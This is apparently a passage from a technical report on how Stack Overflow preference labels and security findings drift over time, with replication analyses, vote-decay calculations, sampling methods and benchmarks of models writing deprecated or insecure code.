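But the repeat also used a newer version of Cppcheck. Zhang and colleagues had not stated which version they used, so Jallow and Bugiel tried 15 and found that version 1.86 came closest to the original results. An appendix to their paper gives the number of snippets with weaknesses for both versions of the analyser on both sets of data. The percentages here are shares of all snippets of five lines or more:

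| | 2018 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 (2.3%) | 20,450 (2.2%) |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 (3.4%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |

On the same 2018 data, the newer analyser found 49 per cent more snippets with weaknesses than the older one. With either version, the number of snippets with weaknesses was 22 to 24 per cent higher in the newer data. The total number of snippets grew by 30 per cent, so the share with weaknesses fell slightly.

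Even the older analyser flagged more snippets in the 2018 data than the original study had, 16,533 against 11,748. One reason is that Jallow and Bugiel left out Guesslang, a program the original team had used to remove code in other languages. They left it out because the old version was no longer available and the latest one found only about half as many C or C++ answers in the same data.

Of the 18,506 additional snippets in the repeat, about 4,800 come from changes to the method, 8,200 from the newer analyser and 5,600 from the newer data. Change on the site accounts for about 30 per cent of the increase.

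Changes on the site are an even less likely explanation for the fall in improvements. Zhang and colleagues found 1,218 snippets whose last version had fewer weaknesses than the first, while the repeat study found 221. The edits made before 2019 are still in the 2022 history, so users would have had to delete about a thousand improved answers or put the flaws back to cause the drop. More plausibly, the two versions of Cppcheck counted different things as weaknesses.

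The types of weakness support the same conclusion. In the original study, 54 per cent of the weaknesses were CWE-908, use of an uninitialised resource. In the repeat, CWE-908 disappeared and CWE-457, use of an uninitialised variable, became common. The two descriptions overlap so much that the newer analyser may have classified the same flaw under a different number. Jallow and Bugiel also describe CWE-476, the use of a null pointer, as new since 2018, but Zhang and colleagues had already reported 246 cases.

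Jallow and Bugiel acknowledge that the old analyser would have isolated the effect of the data better. They chose the new one because a researcher doing the study later would have used it. That is a reasonable way to test whether a published result would come out the same today, but it doesn't show that the code on the site became less secure.

### Repeating the test of DICOS

DICOS, a detector published by Hong, Woo and Lee in 2021, uses edit histories to find insecure code. It compares the first and latest versions of an answer and looks for changes in security-sensitive functions, the order in which the code runs, and security-related words. It classifies the answer as insecure if it finds at least two of these three kinds of change.

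| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2020 | 2022 |
| Answers with more than one version | 668,520 | 1,046,052 |
| Answers flagged | 12,458 | 30,359 |
| Precision | 91% | 11% |
| Recall | 93% | 87% |

In the repeat, about nine in ten alarms were false. Jallow and Bugiel blame the evolution of the site's code. This is plausible, because as answers collect edits, more of them will show two kinds of change for harmless reasons. But the repeat adds less than two years of editing, and the software also had problems.

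The DICOS team's released code had several bugs, which Jallow and Bugiel fixed, and some of its methods were incomplete. Its procedure for pairing old and new code produced many false matches. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the software on the original 2020 data, it flagged 26,550 answers, more than twice the published 12,458. The DICOS team didn't reply to their questions about the difference.

If the released software really had 91 per cent precision on the 2020 data, about 24,200 of its 26,550 alarms would have been correct. Moving to the 2022 data added about 3,800 alarms. Even if all of those were false, precision would still be about 80 per cent as long as the earlier alarms stayed as they were. For precision to fall to 11 per cent, most of the earlier alarms would also have had to become false.

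Jallow and Bugiel didn't measure the precision of the released software on the 2020 data, which would have settled the question. Different people also judged the alarms in the two studies and may have applied different standards. The 11 per cent figure is a good reason to check the released version of DICOS before using it, but poor evidence of how fast detectors go out of date.

The recall of 87 per cent is also misleading. The researchers calculated it from 223 insecure answers in their samples, where the share of flagged answers was far higher than on the site. In the full data, DICOS flagged 30,359 answers and left about a million unflagged. At 11 per cent precision, about 3,300 of the flagged answers were insecure. If only 1 per cent of the unflagged answers were insecure, DICOS missed about 10,000, and its recall was closer to 25 per cent.

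### Repeating the Python and JavaScript studies

Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019), the source of the earlier figure of 0.7 per cent of code blocks, searched Python answers for functions that programmers often use insecurely. The answers were to questions linked from Python files on GitHub. Jallow and Bugiel ran the study's public code on the 2018 data and got the same numbers, so a faulty reconstruction of the method is a less likely explanation here than for DICOS.

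| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2018 | 2022 |
| Questions | 10,861 | 12,095 |
| Answers | 44,966 | 72,202 |
| Code blocks | 529,054 | 239,575 |
| Questions with an insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Insecure code blocks | 3,660 | 6,506 |

The share of questions with an insecure answer fell by almost three-quarters, but the other rows don't support the conclusion that Python answers became safer. In the last row, whose totals are added up from the paper's counts for each type of flaw, the share of insecure blocks rose from 0.7 to 2.7 per cent.

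The number of code blocks also fell by more than half while the number of answers grew by 61 per cent. The original data had nearly 12 blocks per answer, and the repeat had about three. Baltes and colleagues found that the middle half of all posts had two code blocks or fewer, so 12 looks far too high for a typical answer. The original count may include several versions of the same block. Until somebody explains the difference, neither the fall per question nor the rise per block is reliable evidence of a trend.

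The JavaScript study, by Campos and colleagues, has less to do with security. They used ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript against coding rules, and reported that every snippet broke at least one. In the newer data, Jallow and Bugiel found nine snippets that broke none, while total violations rose from 5.6 million to 7.4 million. Most violations concerned style, such as missing semicolons and inconsistent quotation marks, so an auditor shouldn't count them as security weaknesses.

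### Following the same Java snippets

The two remaining studies, both by Fischer and colleagues, examined encryption code in Java and used classifiers that are no longer available. Jallow and Bugiel therefore checked what had happened by September 2023 to the snippets that the original teams had labelled secure or insecure. The extended version gives the results.

Of the first study's 4,019 labelled snippets, 2,370 could be traced, and 331 of those had changed since March 2016. Two researchers read the edits and found that 256 were cosmetic and 22 changed how the code worked without affecting security. Another 44 were relevant to security but did not change the label. Only nine edits turned an insecure snippet into a secure one. The traced snippets included 687 insecure ones, so users had fixed about 1.3 per cent of them in seven and a half years.

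The second study had labelled 16,343 snippets, and only eight of those labels would have changed in the five years after its data collection. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the specialist knowledge to recognise and repair such code.

These results show that the labels of old snippets changed very little, but they don't show whether the overall rate of insecure code also stayed stable. Since the first study's snapshot, users had posted 24,767 new answers with tags related to encryption, and nobody has classified them. The comparison is still useful because it followed the same snippets under the same definition of security.

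The Java results also show that fixes in a specialised field are likely to yield few preference pairs. Nine usable edits in seven years are too few to train a reward model, although they could serve as test cases. Common flaws such as SQL injection may yield more edits, but an auditor would have to search for them.

### Dating an audit and checking the detector again

A result such as "3 per cent of winning answers are insecure" is hard to interpret without the date of the snapshot and the version of the analyser. The auditor should record both, along with the list of rules and which version of each answer was checked. The auditor should also keep a working copy of the software and a copy of the data. The old version of Guesslang had disappeared within a few years, and Jallow and Bugiel note in their slides on the replication study that the Internet Archive preserves only the latest snapshot.

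When a new snapshot arrives, the auditor should run the old analyser on it before switching to a new one. Any difference from the previous audit then comes from the data. Running the new analyser on the old snapshot shows how much the change of software affects the results. This takes two extra runs and would have prevented most of the confusion over the C and C++ results.

The auditor should also check a fresh random sample of alarms on each snapshot. A small sample is enough to show a large drop in precision. If a detector's precision is still 91 per cent, about 45 of 50 alarms will be correct, but if it has fallen to 11 per cent, only five or six will be. The auditor should take a new sample of answers without alarms too, in case the detector has started to miss more flaws.

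If neither the code nor the security rules have changed since the last audit, the auditor can keep the labels made by hand and review only new and edited answers. In the first Java study, that would have meant rereading 331 snippets instead of 2,370. When a rule changes, as it did for TLS 1.1, the auditor has to recheck every snippet the rule affects, including those that nobody has edited.

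## Measuring how far the preference labels have drifted

To find how many preference labels are wrong today, an auditor needs the share of pairs with a label flip, where the answer that originally lost now wins by recent votes or today's standards. Counting outdated and insecure answers isn't enough, because both answers in a pair may have the same fault. Recent votes exist for many more pairs than experts could read, but they reflect what readers saw and liked. Expert reviews and code checks are slower, but they measure more directly which answer is better today.

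Stack Overflow had to deal with old votes on its own pages, and in 2021 it set out to test other ways of ordering answers.

### Unpinning the accepted answer

Stack Overflow used to pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. Philippe (2021), in *The loop our community public platform roadmap for Q3 2021*, announced a test comparing this order with sorting by score alone, as part of a project on outdated answers. Stack Overflow removed the pin in September 2021, a change users had been requesting since 2013. Other sites in the network kept the pin unless their communities asked for the change. For example, Ask Ubuntu removed it and Super User kept it.

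The accepted answer, which was pinned to the top, was usually written soon after the question. In data on 250 Stack Exchange communities, *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that the median accepted answer arrived within four and a half hours. According to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), Gantayat and colleagues found in 2015 that once an answer was accepted, users voted for it over alternatives that had previously had similar or higher scores. Users may have been responding to the accepted mark, the answer's position or both.

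Scores from before September 2021 therefore partly reflect the pin. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) handles this by discarding every vote an accepted answer received after its acceptance. Using the same filter to label pairs would introduce a new bias against accepted answers. If an accepted answer received 5 votes before acceptance and 200 after it, and its rival received 50 in total, the filter would leave 5 votes against 50. An auditor who wants to exclude votes cast after the acceptance has to exclude them for both answers.

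### The Trending sort

The same project explored a sort order called Trending, which Philippe described as giving recent votes more weight than older ones. Stack Overflow announced in a post about the sort menu that it planned to add Trending.

An auditor can estimate how many preference pairs would flip by applying the same kind of weighting, vote decay, to the dataset's own pairs. Counting the questions whose top answer changes isn't enough. If the second of five answers overtakes the first, only one of the ten possible pairs flips, and answers further down the page can change places without affecting the top one.

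### A worked label flip

Suppose a vote loses half its value each year, so that its half-life is one year. The formula is then:

weight of a vote = 0.5^(age in years)

decayed score = sum of the weights of upvotes − sum of the weights of downvotes

Suppose answer A has 120 upvotes, answer B has 30, and neither has any downvotes:

| Answer | Upvotes | Age | Weight of each | Decayed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
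| A | 100 | 8 years | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| A | 20 | 1 year | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| B | 10 | 2 years | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 20 | 6 months | 0.71 | 14.1 |

A's decayed score is 10.4 and B's is 16.6, so the label flips even though A has four times as many votes.

The winner depends on the half-life. At two years B still wins, by 21.8 to 20.4, but at three years A wins by 31.6 to 24.1. The winner changes at about 2.2 years. No half-life is right for every subject, since advice on a fast-moving web framework goes out of date sooner than advice on sorting a list. An auditor should therefore report the flip rate for several half-lives and set aside the pairs whose winner depends on which half-life is used.

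### Where to find the vote dates

In the snapshots, the file `Votes.xml` gives the date and type of each vote and the number of the post it belongs to. `Posts.xml` contains the totals but not the dates of the votes behind them. The Data Explorer has the same tables, so an auditor can calculate decayed scores for a few answers with a short query:

```sql
SELECT PostId,
       SUM(CASE VoteTypeId WHEN 2 THEN 1 ELSE -1 END
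           * POWER(0.5E0, DATEDIFF(day, CreationDate,
                                   '2026-10-24') / 365.25))
FROM Votes
WHERE VoteTypeId IN (2, 3) AND PostId IN (101, 102)
GROUP BY PostId
```

Type 2 is an upvote and type 3 is a downvote. The numbers 101 and 102 stand for the two answers. Without the `E0`, the database rounds each weight to one decimal place.

The best-known public preference sets don't include vote dates. The Hugging Face set gives each answer's ID number and a grade calculated from its votes with Anthropic's formula, so an auditor can look up the votes and their dates in a snapshot. Stanford's SHP gives the scores and posting dates of the two Reddit comments in each pair, but an auditor can't look up when the votes were cast because Reddit doesn't publish the dates of individual votes.

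### Separating flips from noise

Decay leaves fewer effective votes, so chance has more influence on the winner. If votes arrive independently, the standard error of the difference between two decayed scores is roughly:

standard error = √(sum of the squared weights of all votes on both answers)

B's lead of 6.3 has a standard error of √15.6, or about 4.0, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.5 to 14. The votes favour B but don't rule out a tie. A's lead in raw votes was much clearer, at 90 with a standard error of 12. The auditor should therefore sort pairs into three groups: those whose winner clearly stays the same, those whose winner clearly changes, and those too close to call. Real votes influence one another, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than this formula gives.

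Some labels would flip by chance even if readers' preferences never changed. To estimate how many, the auditor can shuffle the dates of the votes cast after both answers in a pair were posted. Each answer keeps the same number of votes, but shuffling removes any link between when people voted and which answer they chose. If 11 per cent of pairs flip in the real data and 7 per cent flip after shuffling, about 4 percentage points reflect a change over time.

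### Objections to using recent votes

Recent votes, like old ones, depend on how many people see an answer. In the earlier example, the old answer gained 100 votes a year and the newer one 30. Under steady voting, a decayed score levels off at about 1.44 times the yearly number of votes. The old answer would have a decayed score of 144 after ten years, and the newer one 42 after five. Decay reduces the old answer's head start but not the advantage it gets from having more readers.

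An auditor can use Stack Overflow's unpinning of accepted answers in September 2021 to measure part of the effect of position on votes. On questions where the accepted answer didn't have the highest score, the change moved it down the page without altering its text. The auditor can compare that answer's share of new votes in the months before and after the change. A sudden fall on Stack Overflow, without a similar fall on Super User, would suggest that the answer had been getting votes because of its position. The comparison would be less informative about two answers that were both far down the page before and after the change.

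A recent vote doesn't prove that an answer is current. A programmer who maintains a ten-year-old system may upvote old code because it is what the system needs. An old answer can also be up to date if someone has edited it. For this reason, *Towards Recency Ranking in Community Question Answering* (2017) defines freshness by how up to date the content is rather than when the answer was posted.

The auditor can use known library changes to test whether recent votes follow current practice. For example, pandas removed `DataFrame.append` in April 2023. The auditor can take questions where one answer uses this method and another uses `pandas.concat`, and calculate the `append` answer's share of the votes cast before and after that date. If the share falls from 70 to 45 per cent, readers probably noticed the removal. If it stays near 70, vote decay won't identify the outdated winners, however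 short the half-life. Using shares instead of totals keeps the site's falling activity from distorting the result.

A downvote cast in 2014 because an answer allowed SQL injection is still correct if the code hasn't changed, so it should keep its full weight. Suppose B also had ten downvotes, all two years old. If they decay, B's score falls from 16.6 to 14.1 and it still beats A. At full weight, they lower B's score to 6.6 and A wins.

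If downvotes never fade while upvotes lose value, any old answer with a few downvotes ends up with a negative score, and popular answers have had more readers who could downvote them. A reasonable compromise is to keep a downvote at full weight only if it was cast on the current code and a comment or code check confirms a lasting fault. Downvotes may also be too scarce to settle many pairs. Stack Overflow's *Alternate sorting orders* (2009) suggests that they are probably much less common than on Reddit because voters lose reputation for casting them.

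### The fall in activity on the site

Few people now post questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals, taken from the Data Explorer:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026. This 99.5 per cent fall began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but was much faster afterwards.

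The counts exclude deleted questions, and older months have had more time for deletions, so the true fall is probably slightly steeper. Counts for recent months are also uncertain. PPC Land reported 1,076 questions for June 2026 and 1,442 for July, while Cornelißen later reported 1,705 and 1,175. Deletions could explain the lower July figure but not the higher June one. None of this changes the overall trend, but an auditor should record the date of every query.

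Votes may not have fallen as far as questions, because people can vote on old answers without asking anything. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* describes an earlier analysis by the engineer Ayhan Fuat Çelik, who found that votes had declined along with visits and questions and estimated that traffic had fallen by about 50 per cent. That analysis predates the lowest question counts. To measure the decline in votes up to the latest snapshot, an auditor can count the entries in the votes table by month, grouped by the year the answer was posted.

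Stack Overflow disputes predictions of its demise. In a reply reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president of community argued that developers now reach the site's knowledge by other routes, but that neither the knowledge nor the company has gone away. Even if that is true, the site still loses votes, because a programmer who gets the substance of an answer from an AI assistant never sees the voting buttons.

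A label may stay the same because voting has stopped, rather than because the answer is still good. If nobody votes on A or B again, both decayed scores halve every year, so their order never changes. B would remain the winner in 2036 even if its code had stopped working in 2027.

As old votes lose weight, a single new vote has more influence on the label. B leads A by 6.3 points now, but after three years without votes the lead would be only 0.8, and one new upvote for A would flip the label. An auditor should require a minimum number of recent votes and treat pairs with fewer as having no recent-vote label.

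The mix of voters has changed too. Until autumn 2025, users needed 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Stack Overflow then extended "free votes" to users below those thresholds (Stack Overflow, 2025). Newcomers may be good judges of whether an answer is easy to follow, but they are less likely to recognise a subtle security weakness. A change in votes after that date could therefore reflect a change in who is voting.

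Because of these problems, the auditor should calculate the flip rate at several dates, such as the end of 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, using only the votes cast by each date. A rate that levels off just as votes become scarce is poor evidence that programming practice has stopped changing. Software released since 2023 will often have too few recent votes to use, and the auditor will then need checks that don't depend on votes.

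### Changes in labels, questions and standards

Label drift is one way an old preference dataset can become less useful. Labels drift when people would now choose the other answer to the same question. In the pandas example, readers might have preferred `append` in 2015 and `concat` in 2024.

The questions programmers ask can change even if every old label remains correct. A dataset from 2012 contains nothing about a library released in 2020, so a reward model trained on it may judge code for that library badly. Fixing this requires adding new questions to the dataset rather than reversing labels.

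Good practice can also change before any voter reacts. The deprecation of TLS 1.1, for example, made answers recommending it outdated even if nobody visited them again. Votes can reflect such a change late or not at all, so an estimate based only on recent votes would miss it.

### Holding out pairs by year

One check is to train a reward model on pairs from one period and test it on pairs from another, which the auditor has kept out of training. Falling accuracy on later pairs is a sign of drift, but later pairs may simply be harder. The auditor needs a second model trained on the later period for comparison. These invented results show how to read the test:

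| Model trained on pairs from | Accuracy on 2012 pairs | Accuracy on 2020 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 72% | 63% |
| 2018–2020 | 65% | 70% |

The older model is 9 points less accurate on the 2020 pairs than on the 2012 pairs, but only 7 points less accurate than the newer model on the 2020 pairs. The 7-point gap is the better estimate of how much accuracy the older model loses because of its age. Both models need the same number of training pairs and the same starting language model. No question should appear in both the training and test data, because a model could score higher on answers it was trained on.

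To measure drift in the labels separately from drift in the questions, the auditor can select pairs in which both answers existed by the end of 2012 and nobody has changed the code since. Each pair gets two labels, one from votes cast in 2013 and 2014 and another from votes in 2021 and 2022. The auditor then trains a model on the early labels and tests it twice on the same held-out pairs, once against each set of labels. If its accuracy is 70 per cent on the early labels and 66 per cent on the late ones, new questions can't explain the difference.

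Random noise could make the labels differ between the two periods, because the later labels may be based on fewer votes. For each pair of answers, the auditor should randomly discard votes from the period with more until both periods have the same number. A change in how prominently answers are displayed could also contribute, especially because accepted answers were unpinned from the top of the page during the later period. The auditor can reduce that risk by using questions without an accepted answer.

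The test may also understate the effect of the old labels if the starting language model was trained on text written in 2025. That model may already treat a method from 2012 as outdated, even though the preference labels favor it.

### Counting the winners that each release makes outdated

An auditor can follow drift without collecting more votes. For each new library release, the auditor adds the newly deprecated or removed functions to the table described earlier and counts the winning answers that call them.

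Suppose a dataset has 8,000 pairs about pandas, and the winning answer in 400 of them (5 per cent) uses `DataFrame.append`. Before January 2022, none of the 400 counts as outdated for that reason. The release of version 1.4 that month moves all 400 to "deprecated, still works", and the release of version 2.0 in April 2023 moves them to "no longer works".

An outdated winner counts as a label flip only if the losing answer is correct, so the auditor next checks the losing answers in those 400 pairs. If 150 of them answer the question correctly with `pandas.concat`, there are 150 flips, or 1.9 per cent of the pandas pairs. In the other 250 pairs, the loser may use the same removed method or have a different fault.

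Plotting these counts by release date shows whether drift is gradual or comes in jumps, which helps decide when to repeat the audit. A major release of one popular library may make more winners outdated than a year of minor releases. The counts are only a lower limit on drift, because they leave out security advice from outside the library and better methods that appear without the old ones being deprecated.

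### Asking experts to judge a random sample

The most direct way to estimate drift is to have programmers who know the subject judge a random sample of pairs by today's standards. They should see the question and both answers, with the answers in random order and without scores, dates or acceptance marks. They should also be able to say that the answers are equally good or that neither is acceptable. Otherwise they would have to invent a preference, and some of these would count as flipped labels.

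If the experts choose the other answer in 52 of 400 pairs, the estimated flip rate is 52/400, or 13 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is:

0.13 ± 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 400) = 0.13 ± 0.033

The true rate is therefore probably between about 10 and 16 per cent. Halving the width of this interval would take about 1,600 pairs. The calculation assumes that each pair comes from a different question. Ten pairs that share one popular outdated answer provide much less information than ten unrelated pairs.

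Experts also make mistakes, and these tend to inflate a low flip rate. Suppose they pick the wrong answer in 5 per cent of pairs, whichever answer is better:

corrected rate = (0.13 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.089

The corrected rate is about 9 per cent. The auditor can estimate the error rate by including pairs whose correct label is certain, such as those where only one answer runs and does what the user asked.

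Some of the 52 labels may have been wrong from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the obsolete answers they found were probably obsolete when posted, so this group could be large. After judging a pair by today's standards, the experts should judge it again by the standards that applied when most of the votes were cast, using documentation from that period. If 36 of the 52 winners were the better answer then, the uncorrected rate of drift is 9 per cent. The other 16 labels are voting errors, which also need repair but don't count as drift.

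If pairs are sampled at random, experts spend much of their time on pairs whose labels are unlikely to have flipped. An auditor can find pairs that are more likely to have flipped with a rule from *Skill over Scale* (2023), which selects answers that were posted at least 18 months after the question, have more than one upvote, and mention another answer. Programmers often write such answers because the older advice has stopped working.

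The results from these pairs need weighting before they count towards the total. Suppose 5 per cent of all pairs contain a late answer of this type, and the experts judge 200 of those and 200 of the rest. If 40 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second have flipped, the rate for the whole dataset is:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.096

Simply averaging the two groups would give 24 per cent, two and a half times the correct figure of 9.6.

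## Testing whether models learn outdated and insecure code

A preference pair with an outdated winner does harm only if a model trained on it then writes or recommends outdated code. Researchers have measured how often models write such code and have partly traced it to training data. Nearly all of this work concerns the code that models are trained on, not the votes used to judge their answers. The best starting point for studying the votes' effect is a calculation.

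### How a small preference can become a strong habit

Reinforcement learning from preferences usually maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β (beta) sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Mathematicians can solve this problem exactly. In the best solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to:

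starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways that are equally good, except that one uses a deprecated call. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds of the deprecated call:

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If the model initially uses the deprecated call 30 per cent of the time, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With a reward gap of 0.4 in favour of the deprecated call and a β of 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.4/0.2), or 7.4, to 3.2. The model then uses the deprecated call 76 per cent of the time.

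A gap of 0.4 is small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model settles on it when 60 per cent of comparable labels favour the deprecated call. The effect of the same gap depends heavily on β:

| β | Answers using the deprecated call |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The result also depends on how often the model used the deprecated call to begin with. With a β of 0.2, a starting rate of 1 per cent would rise to 7 per cent, so a model that already follows current practice has some protection.

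Best-of-N sampling can have a similar effect. If the reward model always scores the deprecated version higher, a system that draws four answers outputs the deprecated call whenever at least one answer contains it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, which is also 76 per cent.

The formula gives the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier. Many also combine the reward model with tests. Suppose code earns an extra point for running on the current version. If the old call fails, its 0.4-point lead becomes a 0.6-point deficit, and its share falls to 2 per cent. Deprecated calls that still work pass the test, as does most insecure code, so the extra point does not reduce their share.

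### How often models write deprecated calls

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. They listed 145 deprecated functions and their replacements in eight Python libraries, then found 28,125 functions in public code that used one or the other. They cut each function off just before the call and asked seven models to write the next line. The models ranged from a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen to GPT-3.5.

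Among completions that used either the deprecated call or its replacement, 25 to 37 per cent used the deprecated call. This rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70 to 90 per cent when the original programmer had gone on to use the deprecated call, and 9 to 18 per cent when the programmer had used the replacement.

The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated functions. For GPT-3.5 the rate was 37 per cent, but would have been about 49 per cent with equal numbers of outdated and current prompts. The rates also exclude the 77 to 91 per cent of completions that used neither call.

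The deprecated share varied widely between libraries: it was below 20 per cent for NumPy but between 50 and 70 per cent for PyTorch, which had moved many functions to a new package with little change in how programmers used them. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble distinguishing old calls from new ones when the surrounding code looks the same. They attribute the models' use of deprecated calls to such calls in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this by training a model on different data.

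All seven models are now old. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested a later generation on 328 Python problems, each specifying a library version. The researchers ran every solution on that version against hidden tests. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library, and failed because it used the deprecated parameter `bw`.

The strongest models solved about half the problems, with OpenAI's o1 highest at 51.2 per cent. GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5 to 58.5 per cent when it received relevant documentation, and to 63.4 per cent when it could instead see the error from a failed test and try again. Not all the failures involve outdated code, because the problems cover releases from 2014 to 2023 and a model could also fail by using a function that was too new.

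### Results for current models and agents

Models released in 2026 do much better, though functions that change still cause them more trouble. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, built about 124,000 test items from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared functions that stayed the same across all the versions with functions that maintainers added, removed or modified:

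| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The numbers are average scores out of 100 on tasks such as filling in a missing call or recalling a function's parameters. The models had no tools and could not reason before answering. When the researchers let three of them reason on the PyTorch tasks, scores rose, but the gap between the two groups of functions still widened in newer releases.

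The models rarely chose a function that did not exist in the requested version. Outdated knowledge showed up more when they had to list a function's parameters from memory. Generally, 6 to 14 per cent of the parameters they listed belonged to a different version. An audit that searches only for deprecated function names would miss these errors.

Describing what the missing function should do raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the library version brought no further gain. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore the version. The evidence for this is weaker if the average covers every function in that task, because only about one in six had changed and naming the version could not have helped with the others.

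Programmers increasingly use agents, which can look up documentation and run their own code. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran two agents three times on each of 60 tasks, without telling them which libraries to use. Claude Opus 5.5 declared a release older than the latest in 29 per cent of the runs that used the expected library, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39 per cent.

Most of these cases came from GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on code, which has no standard command for fetching the latest version. Both agents relied on memory and declared an old version in all 30 runs. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the current release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10 per cent for Opus and 22 per cent for DeepSeek. In Python projects, neither agent declared an old version, mostly because they used a command that looks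 up the latest version.

How often each agent looked things up also explains much of the difference between the two. For Java libraries, Opus checked the official index in 24 of 30 runs and ended with an old version in 6. DeepSeek checked in only 14 and ended with an old version in 19.

An old version number is a different fault from a deprecated call, and sometimes the agent chose the old version deliberately for compatibility. But the results suggest that outdated training matters less when an agent checks a current source. Running the code will also reveal a removed function, though it may not reveal a deprecated one that still works. Documentation is not always enough either. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 66 per cent of the code written by eleven mostly older models ran correctly, even with full documentation in the prompt.

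### Does insecure training code lead to insecure output?

The direct way to test whether models learn insecure code is to train one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset without its insecure code. Xia and Alalfi did this in *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), using 113,811 Python functions from GitHub. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flagged 6,965 of them, or 6 per cent. The researchers trained one copy of CodeT5, a small model for code, on all the functions and another on only those that Bandit had not flagged.

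They then gave both models five tasks with well-known security risks, such as encrypting text and running a command. On four of the five, neither model wrote code that worked well enough to judge its security. One output repeated the same two lines 54 times. The models could be compared only on the fifth task, looking up a user in a database. The model trained on everything inserted the name directly into the query, which allows SQL injection, while the other used a safe placeholder. Both programs needed corrections to run.

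One task provides almost no evidence, and Xia and Alalfi themselves call their support for the hypothesis weak. The design also had a flaw that would hide an effect. CodeT5's developers had pre-trained it on the collection that the functions came from, so the "clean" model had probably seen the insecure functions.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, used a much larger sample but did not control the training data. They took 16,899 small bugs from Java projects, each with its fix, and checked whether either version appeared in The Stack v2, a public collection of code used to train several open models:

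| Version found in the training data | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 67% |
| Both | 13% |
| Only the fix | 14% |
| Only the bug | 7% |

The researchers gave the models the code leading up to each bug and sampled five completions. In every group, the models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix. They did so most often when the training data contained only the bug, and having only the fix in the data helped little.

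Some of this difference may come from the bugs themselves. Those in the bug-only group lasted an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) before anyone fixed them, compared with 6,373 for the fix-only group. A bug that programmers overlook for longer may look more natural to both people and models. The programmer who made the mistake also wrote the code before it, so that code may lead models towards the same mistake.

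The researchers also measured whether the models assigned a higher probability to the bug or the fix, and the result depended on the measure. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix a higher average probability per token (a token is a short piece of text) in 62 per cent of pairs where it had seen only the fix and 44 per cent where it had seen only the bug. When the researchers compared the probability of the least likely token in each version, the fix scored higher in 68 per cent of the first group and 78 per cent of the second.

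Al-Kaswan and colleagues take the second measure as a sign that models recognise correct code regardless of what they have seen. But it is odd that seeing only the bug would increase the preference for the fix. Length could explain this, because the fix was longer than the bug more often in the fix-only group, and longer code has more chances to contain an unlikely token. An auditor who compares two versions by probability should therefore keep them the same length.

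These were ordinary bugs, not security weaknesses, but the study supports the idea that adding good examples may not be enough if the bad ones remain, which also matters for insecure code.

### Stack Overflow answers compared with model output

Rashidi used the text patterns described earlier to compare 411 programs by nine open-weight models with Stack Overflow answers, across 31 tasks that involve security. Each piece of code's score was the share of secure practices it contained minus the share of insecure ones, so it could range from −1 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the models and 0.12 for the answers, whereas the two would be about equal if models simply copied Stack Overflow.

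The contrast was clearest for passwords, where every model program matched the pattern for a suitably slow function and most of the answers did not. None of the model programs built a database query by joining text, compared with 12 per cent of the answers. But in the relevant tasks, 36 to 50 per cent of the model programs had a secret key written directly into the code, while none of the answers did. The model programs also ran commands unsafely in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for the answers.

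The overall gap probably exaggerates the models' advantage. Their programs were on average more than three times as long as the answers, so they had more room for both secure practices and secrets. Many answers dealt with a narrow question and left the rest of the program to the reader. Some were written before today's recommendations existed.

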